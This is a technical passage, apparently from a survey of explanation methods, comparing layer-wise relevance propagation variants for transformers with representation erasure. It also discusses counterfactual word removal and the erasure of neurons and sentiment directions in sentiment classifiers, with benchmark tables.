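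Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended this to AttnLRP and proved that it works for each rule. The proof for the equal split takes a few lines. Let z = a · b be a product in the network, and replace it with

ẑ = ½ · a · b + [½ · a · b]

where the square brackets mark the detached half. The value is unchanged, so the network's predictions stay the same. The slope of ẑ with respect to a is now ½ · b, because the detached half contributes nothing. If g is the slope of the target class's score with respect to ẑ, gradient times input gives the product a relevance of R = g · z, and gives the factor a

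R_a = a · (½ · b · g) = ½ · z · g = ½ · R

The same calculation gives b the other half. Without the change, each factor would receive all of R, and the product would pass back twice the relevance it received. For an activation function, detaching the ratio of output to input produces the identity rule. The softmax inside attention needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient times input.

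This method also avoids the divisions that make explicit LRP need the constant ε. Arras and colleagues timed it on 1,000 sentences against LXT, the software library released with AttnLRP. LXT applied every rule explicitly at the time. Their version was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on the base version of BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B, depending on the graphics processor. LXT's documentation now describes the explicit version as slow. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar modified gradient to explain a forecasting model in one backward pass.

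### A test with a known answer

It is hard to tell from film reviews which version is better, because nobody knows in advance which words the classifier used. In the same 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues therefore tested subject-verb agreement instead. In "the reviews of the film are", the verb has to be plural because of "reviews", even though the singular "film" is closer to it. They collected about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences with at least one such distracting noun between subject and verb, and asked language models to choose between the singular and plural forms of the verb. For the sentences that a model got right, they explained the difference between the two forms' scores and checked whether the relevance fell on the subject. A grammar-parsing program had marked the subjects, so a few may be marked wrongly.

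They used four measures. The first is how often the subject is among the two most relevant tokens (the words or pieces of words that a transformer takes as input). The second is the average of one divided by the subject's rank, and the third is the subject's share of all positive relevance. The fourth is how often the subject is the only token with positive relevance. On the fourth measure, gradient times input scored highest, at 50% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. Every other method did worse than guessing. Arras and colleagues concluded that this measure is based on a wrong assumption, because words other than the subject can reasonably support the right verb.

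The table gives the results for the top-two measure. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method, also treats attention weights as constants but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 69% | 78% | – | 78% | 29% | 8% |
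| BERT large | 56% | 64% | – | 56% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 74% | 71% | 87% | 59% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% | 89% | 58% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 88% | 69% | 28% | 37% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 89% | 61% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama 3, but CP-LRP beats it on both GPT-2 models. On the smaller BERT, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP, and slightly better on the rank-based measure (0.72 against 0.71). CP-LRP and AttnLRP rank in the same order on the small and large model of each family, so the order is probably not an accident of one network. Arras and colleagues could not explain why it differs between families whose components are so similar.

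The benchmark tests whether a model chooses the right verb, which usually depends on one noun. This differs from sentiment classification, where the verdict of a review may depend on dozens of words, including some that suggest the opposite verdict. The benchmark also relies on the assumption that a model which chooses the right verb did so because of the subject. Its most useful finding for sentiment is that a ranking of LRP versions on one family of transformers may not hold on another.

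### Results on film reviews

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford treebank, and on IMDB. In one test, they blanked out every word in a text, then restored the words from most to least relevant, recording the probability of the correct class. In the other, they blanked out words starting with those whose relevance was smallest in absolute value, and measured the squared change in the scores. A good explanation has a large area under the curve in the restoring test and a small one in the blanking test.

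| Method | Restoring, SST-2 | Restoring, IMDB | Blanking, SST-2 | Blanking, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from the rule for layer normalisation. In the restoring test, the attention rule on its own slightly worsened the results on IMDB, and adding it to the normalisation rule on SST-2 changed almost nothing. The attention rule helped more in the blanking test. The success of CP-LRP on these reviews is therefore only weak evidence that attention weights should receive no relevance. These experiments used ordinary gradients in the remaining layers, including the activation functions, so they did not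 test a complete set of LRP rules.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two versions on IMDB reviews, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72, with an uncertainty of about 0.05. A method that combines attention weights with gradients came closest to CP-LRP, at 1.61. Gradient times input scored 0.12, barely above a random order at −0.01.

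This is a large gap on sentiment data, and it is consistent with the later grammar results for Llama 3. The gap may not be the same for a BERT classifier, and the order might reverse on GPT-2. The developers of each version ran these tests themselves, and all of the tests use texts with missing words, which are off-distribution for the model.

### Relevance for word positions

A transformer processes all words side by side, so it needs separate information about their order. BERT adds a learned list of numbers for each position to the word's embedding. Llama instead rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP lose the relevance belonging to these position encodings. For the first kind, with E_i the word's embedding, P_i its position numbers and z_i their sum, they apply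 the epsilon rule:

R(P_i) = P_i · R(z_i) / (P_i + E_i + ε)

When a transformer encodes position by rotating queries and keys, the position receives half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key in every layer. The method then adds this positional relevance to the word's own relevance, which AttnLRP computes.

On IMDB, the restoring test score for Llama 2 7B rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796, and the squared error fell by 14.5%. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the paper's text reports a 51% reduction in that error, but its table shows that this figure is for a variant that uses positional relevance alone. The full method cut the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92, and did slightly worse than AttnLRP in the blanking test (4.08 against 4.03).

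Positional relevance alone scored 0.771 in the restoring test on the 7B model, close to AttnLRP. This score probably reflects where the model attends as well as word order, because the formula for rotations derives positional relevance from the queries and keys, which also depend on the word itself.

The gains also depend on how Bakish and colleagues add up the layers' contributions. They keep only the positive ones, so that negative ones in the last layers don't cancel the rest. Without this step, their method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for Llama 2 7B. But the step also prevents any word from having negative relevance, which is a serious loss when explaining sentiment.

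### Rules for any network

Each new transformer design used to need its own LRP implementation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which attaches the rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication instead of to whole layers. Its rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks for text, images and sound. The main technical obstacle was that training software discards values it does not need for computing gradients. The gradient of a + b does not depend on a or b, so the software does not store them, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed calculations.

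Lee and Millan Arias tested the system on question answering and images. The most relevant token was inside the correct answer for 94% of questions with one model and 95% with another, and on an image transformer the system matched AttnLRP. They report no results on sentiment, where their rule for additions could matter because it divides relevance among the added terms in proportion to their absolute size. In the "not good" network, this rule turned "good" from evidence against the negative class into evidence for it.

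In 2026, researchers were still divided over whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a new method for image transformers, DAVE, that holds these attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice adjustable. Its method, a close relative of LRP, sends separate signals back through the queries, keys and values, and combines them using three weights that sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the values amounts to treating attention as constant.

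Jantsch and colleagues tested their adjustable weights on IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B by setting the embeddings of selected tokens to zero and tracking the probability of the right answer. Zeroing the highest-ranked tokens lowered their summary measure of this probability to 69.3, while keeping only those tokens left it at 99.5. The difference of 30.2 was far larger than the differences for last-layer attention weights, the best competitor (11.9), and gradient times input (1.7). The comparison did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so it does not show whether the adjustable weights improve on either.

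## How does representation erasure measure importance?

Erasure measures the importance of a part by comparing the model's predictions before and after removing it, so it doesn't need a rule for every kind of operation in the network, as LRP does. In their 2016 paper, Li and colleagues first measured the effect of removing one part at a time, then searched for the smallest group of words whose removal changes the predicted label.

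### The basic procedure

The procedure starts with a trained classifier and a sentence with a known label. The classifier reads the sentence and gives the correct label a probability P, from which Li and colleagues compute

S = −log P

The paper calls S the log-likelihood, but it is the negative log-likelihood, so it grows without limit as P approaches zero. The chosen part is then set to zero, and the classifier runs again to give a new value, S′. The importance of the part is the change in S divided by the original S, averaged over examples. The average covers all examples when the part is a dimension, and the test sentences that contain the word when the part is a word.

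Representation erasure keeps the classifier's weights fixed. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) contrasts this with leave-one-covariate-out, which trains a new model without the feature in question. Retraining shows how useful a feature is for learning the task. But the new model may learn to use other features instead, so its performance does not show what the original model relied on.

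### The sign of the formula

With E as the set of examples, the published formula is

I = (1/|E|) · Σ (S − S′) / S

The formula has the wrong sign for the results in the same paper. If erasing a word hurts the prediction, S′ is larger than S and the formula gives a negative number. In the paper's tables, however, the most important words have large positive scores, up to 104 for "masterpiece", and Li and colleagues explain negative scores as cases where erasure improved the prediction. Reading S as the ordinary log-likelihood does not correct the sign, because reversing the signs of both S and S′ leaves the ratio unchanged.

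The tables therefore seem to come from the opposite difference:

I = (1/|E|) · Σ (S′ − S) / S

The range of scores in the tables strongly suggests that the paper calculated them with the printed formula reversed. The printed formula cannot exceed +1, but the tables include a score of 104. The reversed formula cannot go below −1, because S′ cannot be negative, and the lowest score in the tables is −0.93.

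### What dividing by S does

The division by S matters more than the sign. Suppose erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.69. S rises from 0.010 to 0.371, which gives a score of about 36. The same drop in probability from 0.60 to 0.30 raises S from 0.51 to 1.20, which gives a score of only about 1.4.

The table compares this relative change with three other measures, using natural logarithms. The log-odds are the logarithm of P / (1 − P), which in a two-class classifier equals the difference between the two classes' scores.

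| Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-likelihood | Fall in log-odds | Relative change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 → 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.7 | 104 |
| 0.99 → 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 → 0.85 | −0.75 | −2.14 | −3.9 | −0.93 |

A word can thus score 104 even though the classifier is still 90% sure of the right answer without it. In the last row, erasing the word turns a badly wrong answer into a fairly confident right one, yet the score is only −0.93. Scores have no upper limit, because S′ can grow indefinitely and S can be close to zero, but they cannot fall below −1, because erasure can at most reduce S to zero. The sizes of positive and negative scores are therefore not comparable.

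Averaging makes this worse. Suppose a word occurs in ten sentences, and erasing it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 in nine of them and from 0.99 to 0.69 in the tenth. Its average score is 4.8, and the tenth sentence contributes three quarters of that. The problem also affects comparisons between networks. "Greatest" scores 9.46 in the bidirectional LSTM and 0.74 in the plain recurrent network, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words. That may be true, but a network that was merely more confident before the erasure would also get higher scores.

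Later work mostly avoids this division. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the undivided fall in log-likelihood to measure how much each part of a prompt affects a language model's answer. This measure would rank the fall in probability from 0.60 to 0.30 above the fall from 0.99 to 0.69. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) takes the same falls in log-likelihood, counts any rise as zero, and divides each fall by the total of the falls. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 and a rise of 0.1 then become shares of 75%, 25% and 0%. The shares are easy to read, but they don't show which words counted against the answer.

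### Ways to remove a word

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. These methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the result. Each choice can change an erasure score.

Li and colleagues erase dimensions by setting them to zero, but they don't specify how they erase words. In 2019, Arras and colleagues erased a word by setting its whole embedding to zero. An LSTM still takes a step when it processes a zeroed word, and its gates still scale the memory. Deleting the word removes that step and makes its neighbours adjacent. Arras and colleagues preferred zeroing because deletion had done worse in an earlier test on grammatical agreement.

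In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) got a different result with a BERT classifier on the two-class Stanford data. They ranked words by three versions of erasure, then deleted the top-ranked words one by one, up to a fifth of the text. Lower average confidence during these deletions means a better ranking. Plain deletion scored 0.424, replacement with a padding token 0.437, and replacement with the token for unknown words 0.446. However, the test also deletes words, which Pham and colleagues say favours plain deletion. When they instead replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, plain deletion came last at 0.507, against 0.497 for the padding token and 0.505 for the unknown-word token. These results give no version a clear advantage.

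Another option is to put likely words in the gap. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, average the classifier's output over words w that a language model proposes from the rest of the sentence:

f(sentence without word i) ≈ Σ_w p(w | rest of sentence) · f(sentence with w in place of word i)

Harbecke and Alt applied the method of replacing a word with likely alternatives to "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. With "nice" or "warm" in place of "forced", the classifier gave the negative class a probability below 0.1%, while with "cold" or "old" it still labelled the sentence negative with high confidence. "Forced" therefore received high relevance, which it did not when they deleted it or replaced it with the unknown-word token. Over the development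 sentences, relevances from the replacement method had an average correlation of only 0.52 with those from deletion and 0.47 with those from the unknown-word token. The replacement method measures how a word differs from its likely alternatives, which is not quite the same as the effect of removing it.

A mask token can also replace the erased input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers this to zeros or average values, which can introduce artificial information. But a mask token represents missing input only if the model was trained to treat it that way. BERT was, because part of its training was guessing masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next word have no such neutral input, and that zero embeddings and padding are outside their training distribution.

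### What to measure, and for which class

Arras and colleagues tested changes in both the target class's score and its probability. Harbecke and Alt note that when relevance is the change in probability, a word's relevances for all the classes add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. A word that supports one class must therefore count against at least one other, whereas with scores it can support every class at once.

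Using the correct label as the target class helps find mistakes. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose true label is negative, "revelatory" scores −0.90 because the network predicts that label much better without the word. If the network had labelled the sentence positive, an explanation of that predicted class would list the same word as support. For a new review without a label, only the predicted class is available as a target.

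Researchers can also erase several words together. In the small "not good" network, the negative score is 5. Erasing "not" lowers it by 7, to −2, while erasing "good" raises it by 1, to 6. Together these changes would lower the score by 6, but erasing both words lowers it by only 5. Erasure has no equivalent of conservation, so one cannot add up single-word effects to get the effect of a phrase. The error may be small for longer passages. On a question-answering task, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time.

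### The cost

Erasing each word in turn takes one forward pass per word, plus one for the intact text. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. An LSTM takes T steps to process T words, so Arras and colleagues estimate about T² steps for erasure and 2T for LRP. For a review of 120 words, that is 14,400 steps against 240. A backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass, about twice as much in image transformers according to *There is More to Attention* (2025). If the same holds for text, LRP takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and erasure still takes about 40 times as much as LRP.

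The gap is wider for embedding dimensions. With 60 dimensions per word, erasing every dimension of the same review separately takes 7,200 passes, whereas LRP covers them all in one backward pass. Erasure does save some work when there are several target classes, because each pass gives the scores for all of them, while LRP needs a new backward pass for each class.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* calls erasure prohibitively expensive for modern networks, yet the paper itself uses it on BERT for both collections of film reviews. Cost is a more serious obstacle for large language models and long inputs. Liu and colleagues reduce it in three ways:

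- A model that reads from left to right computes the same internal values for everything before the removed part, so a program can store and reuse them. This saves about half the work without changing the result, but it doesn't apply to BERT, where every word can affect every other.
- The program can erase whole paragraphs first, and then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
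- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. In their tests, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave scores that correlated highly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Combining these made the calculation more than 300 times as fast in some settings, at the price of an approximate answer.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, replace removal with a gradual reduction in the attention other words can give to a part of the text. They use gradients to measure how the output starts to change as attention to each part falls, and random combinations of these reductions to estimate the curvature. If these higher-order effects shrink fast enough, the number of model runs needed for an error of size ε grows as √(log(1/ε)) / ε, regardless of the number of words. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method of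 this kind can do fundamentally better. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, before an unspecified constant factor, so the method would probably not save any runs on a 120-word review. Their experiment had only 12 passages, and they acknowledge that direct erasure may be faster at that size.

### The smallest set of words that changes the label

Removing one word often leaves the label unchanged. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, deleting a single token lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on Stanford sentences by only 3.5 percentage points, from 87.8%. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal from a text e changes the predicted label L:

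minimise |D| subject to L(e without D) ≠ L(e)

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier method, published by Martens and Provost in 2014, that finds small sets of words whose removal changes a document classifier's decision. In a linear classifier, each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so removing the words with the largest contributions first gives the smallest set. In a neural network, the effect of removing one word depends on which others remain, so this order may not give the smallest set. Testing every subset is impractical, because a text of 120 words has more than 10³⁶ of them.

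Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the policy, to find approximate solutions. For each word in the text, the policy computes a probability of removal from the classifier's internal representation at that word, then randomly removes or keeps the word according to that probability. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, then classifies the remaining text. If the label changes, the policy receives a reward of 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed; otherwise it receives nothing. Changing the label by removing two words earns 0.5, while removing ten earns 0.1.

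To favour whole phrases over scattered words, they subtract a contiguity penalty:

R = (1/|D|) · [1 if the label changes, otherwise 0] − γ · Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Here z_t is 1 if the policy removes word t and 0 if it keeps it, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over neighbouring words within each sentence and counts the switches between keeping and removing. Suppose γ is 0.01 and removing any of several groups of four words would change the label. Removing four neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence causes two switches, so the reward is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. Removing four separate words causes eight switches, which lowers the reward to 0.17.

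Training makes choices more likely when their reward exceeds what another network predicted for that text, and less likely when it falls short. The resulting set of erased words may not be the smallest that changes the label, and may not change the label at all. With the same γ, changing the label by removing ten separate words would earn 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, less than the zero earned by removing nothing. The penalty can therefore steer the policy away from explanations that depend on many scattered words. Any change of label counts, so on a five-point scale, moving a review from 4 to 3 is enough.

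Other methods change words instead of removing them. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of turning "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie". The result is a normal sentence, but the explanation depends on the choice of replacement as well as the original word.

### The hotel reviews

Li and colleagues tried the search on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. They collected about 870,000 reviews, which averaged 120 words and had separate ratings from 1 to 5 for aspects such as service and location. Guests who like one aspect tend to like the others, so a classifier could often predict the rating for the rooms from praise for the staff. Li and colleagues therefore picked, for each of four aspects, the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the average rating of the other aspects.

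Li and colleagues explained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network that uses attention over words and sentences. The published results are the same four reviews marked up for each classifier. For the memory network, the policy mostly removed phrases about the relevant aspect. For the LSTM, it had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects or the hotel in general. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better sentiment model. Four selected reviews are weak evidence for this, and the paper reports neither the average number of words removed nor a comparison with a simpler search.

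The classifiers' accuracy on five classes is also a problem. The comparison includes two support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier, one using single words and the other word pairs.

| Classifier | Service | Location | Rooms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 40.1% | 53.8% | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| SVM, word pairs | 43.2% | 53.1% | 41.1% | 46.1% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 37.5% | 51.4% | 29.8% | 30.5% |
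| Memory network | 43.2% | 54.0% | 39.4% | 38.0% |

The LSTM did worse than both SVMs on every aspect and mislabelled about 70% of the reviews for rooms and value. When the policy removed a passage about the staff to change a rating for the rooms, the LSTM may have based its rating on that passage, or the policy may have missed a smaller and more sensible set of words. An exhaustive search on very short reviews could have distinguished these possibilities, but Li and colleagues did not report one.

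## What does erasing embedding dimensions and hidden units reveal?

Li and colleagues also erased individual embedding dimensions and hidden units in networks they had already trained, to find where the networks store information. Erasing words shows only which parts of a text a classifier responds to.

### A dominant dimension that the task can do without

The experiments used two sets of pretrained 50-dimensional embeddings, word2vec and GloVe. A separate network was trained for each of eight tasks, with an embedding layer, two hidden layers of 50 units each, and an output layer. In three tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, the network received a word and its neighbours. In the other five, it received a single word and predicted a property such as its suffix, frequency or sentiment. The sentiment task therefore used a dictionary of opinion words instead of reviews, and had only 446 test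 words in three classes.

With word2vec, the networks relied on some dimensions more than others, and related tasks sometimes relied on the same ones. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues retrained the networks without it, dimension 26 became dominant instead. After they removed both, importance spread over most of the other dimensions.

| GloVe dimensions used in training | Sentiment accuracy | Part-of-speech accuracy | Error in predicting word frequency |
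|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 85.7% | 91.2% | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 81.8% | 91.5% | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 86.0% | 91.4% | 0.413 |
| All 50, with dropout | 82.0% | 85.7% | 0.861 |

The original networks depended heavily on dimension 31, but new networks trained without it did about as well. Sentiment accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.8%, which is about 17 more mistakes on 446 words and may be chance. It rose to 86.0% when dimension 26 was also removed, which would be strange if either dimension held something essential about sentiment.

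Dimensions 26 and 31 both track how common a word is. Word frequency accounts for 55% of the variation in the size of dimension 31 and 27% in dimension 26. Erasing both also hurt performance on frequency prediction more clearly than on any other task. Li and colleagues conclude that frequency is useful for many tasks, but that the other dimensions hold enough of the same information to make up for losing these two.

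A trained network can depend on a dimension that its task doesn't require. Suppose two dimensions, x1 and x2, always have the same value, and the network learns to compute the score as 2·x1. Erasing x1 reduces the score to zero, while erasing x2 has no effect. But a network trained without x1 would learn 2·x2 and make identical predictions. Erasure correctly shows that the first network uses x1, though it uses x1 rather than x2 only by an accident of training.

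Retraining and erasure can give very different results in larger networks too. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) found that the two differed by roughly a factor of ten in some networks that label each item of a sequence. These networks normalised their numbers using statistics from the whole sequence, so erasing a component also cut a path that carried other information.

Replacing values with zero may also exaggerate the importance of some dimensions. If a dimension is close to 3 for every word, it cannot help tell words apart, but the network will have adjusted to it as if it were a bias. Setting it to zero then disturbs every prediction, whereas setting it to its average would change almost nothing.

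### Dropout and higher layers

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero at each training step. A network that relied on x1 alone would fail whenever dropout removed it, so training favours a score like x1 + x2, which still works when either is removed. Li and colleagues found that dropout made importance more even across dimensions. The influence of dimensions 31 and 26 fell sharply in most tasks, though they still stood out for predicting frequency.

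With GloVe, the dropout that produced this evenness also lowered accuracy on sentiment and parts of speech and more than doubled the error on frequency. The evenness also makes a low erasure score ambiguous, because the network may ignore the dimension or may use it along with several others that carry the same information.

Importance was also spread more evenly across the units in higher layers, and single units there generally had lower scores. This may be because each embedding dimension feeds all 50 units of the next layer. Erasing a dimension removes its signal from all of them, whereas erasing one of those units leaves the signal in the other 49. Li and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the final decision is more robust to changes in any one unit. The higher layers still matter as a whole, since erasing an entire layer would leave the network with nothing to classify.

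### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim that one hidden unit holds sentiment comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character and without sentiment labels. A linear classifier that took the final values of the model's memory units as input reached 91.8% accuracy on the two-class Stanford data.

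On IMDB, a threshold on a single unit in that classifier classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the model stores almost all its information about sentiment in this unit. They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated new reviews, which made the reviews mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively, so the unit influences the sentiment of the generated text and is not just correlated with it.

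In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron. Using the language model's published weights, they trained new linear classifiers on all the units, on all the units except the sentiment neuron, and on that neuron alone.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford, two classes | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
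| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on IMDB and did not change it on the Stanford sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most did better on the Stanford data than the sentiment neuron alone. A great deal of information about sentiment must therefore lie outside the neuron. But matching it took about a hundred other units, so the information is unusually concentrated in that neuron.

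The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, as Radford and colleagues found, but not necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after every removal, so their results do not show that the original classifier made little use of the neuron. Erasing a unit from a linear classifier without retraining changes the score by the unit's value times its weight, and this unit's weight was unusually large.

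The final memory values also depend heavily on how a text ends. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole sentence still scored 89.13% with the added word. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word had little effect, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. The importance of a hidden unit in a recurrent network therefore depends partly on when its value is read.

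### From single units to directions

A network can also store sentiment as a pattern across many units. If 100 units each carry 1% of the signal, erasing any one of them removes only 1%, so no unit looks important. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that replacing the values of individual units cannot isolate such a feature when several features share the same units. Researchers therefore look for a direction, which assigns each unit a fixed weight so that the weighted sum of the units' values measures how strongly the feature is present.

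Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found a direction of this kind in several families of transformer language models. Positive sentiment lies towards one end and negative sentiment towards the other. They located it with a small set of template sentences, such as a film review with a positive or negative adjective, and then tested it on real reviews. To erase the direction from a hidden state x, one replaces the part of x that lies along it with the average:

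x′ = x − (x · d − m) · d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, x · d is the weighted sum, and m is the average of x · d over a set of texts. The part of x at right angles to d does not change.

In the main tests, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B a Stanford sentence followed by "Review Sentiment:" and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

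| What they erased, in every layer | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 62% |
| Random directions, at every token | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% |
| The whole hidden state, at commas only | 81% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so erasing this one direction removed about three quarters of the model's advantage over chance. The random directions show that erasing just any direction would not do this much damage. On 2,000 IMDB reviews, also chosen because the model had classified them correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

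A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model collects the sentiment of the preceding phrase there. Erasing the sentiment direction at commas did almost as much damage as replacing everything the model stored at them. If erasing words gives a comma a high importance score, the explanation might therefore look absurd but still be faithful to the model.

The result also depends on how one finds the direction. In a smaller Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component between positive and negative Stanford phrases. Swapping along a direction chosen for its effect on the model's output reversed 53.5% of the predictions, compared with 14.8% for a direction found only by sorting the hidden states into two groups. Erasing a direction found by sorting would therefore understate how much the model relies on sentiment stored as a direction.

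Single neurons still matter because they write to the sentiment direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), describes a neuron in GPT-2 small that responds to negative words after a contraction of "not". *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that a few neurons per layer can account for most of the effect on similar directions for emotions. Zeroing the top two to four in each layer sharply reduced the emotion signal, and zeroing as many as 128 reduced it little further. The experiment measured this signal inside the model, not the emotion in the generated text.

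### Removing a feature or only hiding it

The direction that represents one feature may also represent others. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four hidden units and then reconstructs them. In one version, two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction made B undetectable but also more than doubled the network's error on A. Positive and negative sentiment similarly lie at opposite ends of one direction, so erasing that direction cannot remove one without affecting the other.

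Samanta and colleagues also trained the network to stop indicating B while keeping the hidden layer fixed. They measured how often an input with B got a higher output for B than an input without it, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The figure was 50.5% after this training. Restoring a single bias in the output layer raised it to 81.5%. The hidden layer still contained the information about B, but the ReLU had set the output to zero.

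When the hidden layer could also change during training, the signal for B nearly vanished and restoring the bias no longer helped. A zero output can therefore mean either that the network has lost a feature or that the hidden layer still encodes it but the output no longer shows it. This is a reason not to treat an inactive output unit in a sentiment classifier as proof that the layers below lack the information.

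A unit can also be partly suppressed instead of set to zero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared full and partial suppression in two language models on five datasets, including one of emotions. The paper's own method multiplies a neuron's value by one minus the estimated probability that the value came from the target concept. For example, a value of 2 with a 90% probability of coming from the concept shrinks to 0.2, while a value typical of other concepts stays almost unchanged.

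In most cases, partial suppression damaged the target concept more, relative to the others, than zeroing did. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried both methods on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of mostly zero features, with the aim that each feature stands for one concept. Partial suppression worked better on these features than on the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but zeroing did so in only 19. The autoencoders separated concepts least well on the emotion dataset, so the approach may help less with sentiment than the totals suggest.

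### Why a small drop does not show that a unit is unused

Erasing a unit that the network uses may have little effect because other units carry the same information or because later parts of the network compensate. Intervening on several units together can also have unexpected effects. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from a transformer that classifies emotions. For one sentence praising a horror podcast, intervening on neuron 700 in layer 10 changed the predicted sentiment, but intervening on that neuron together with two or three others did not.

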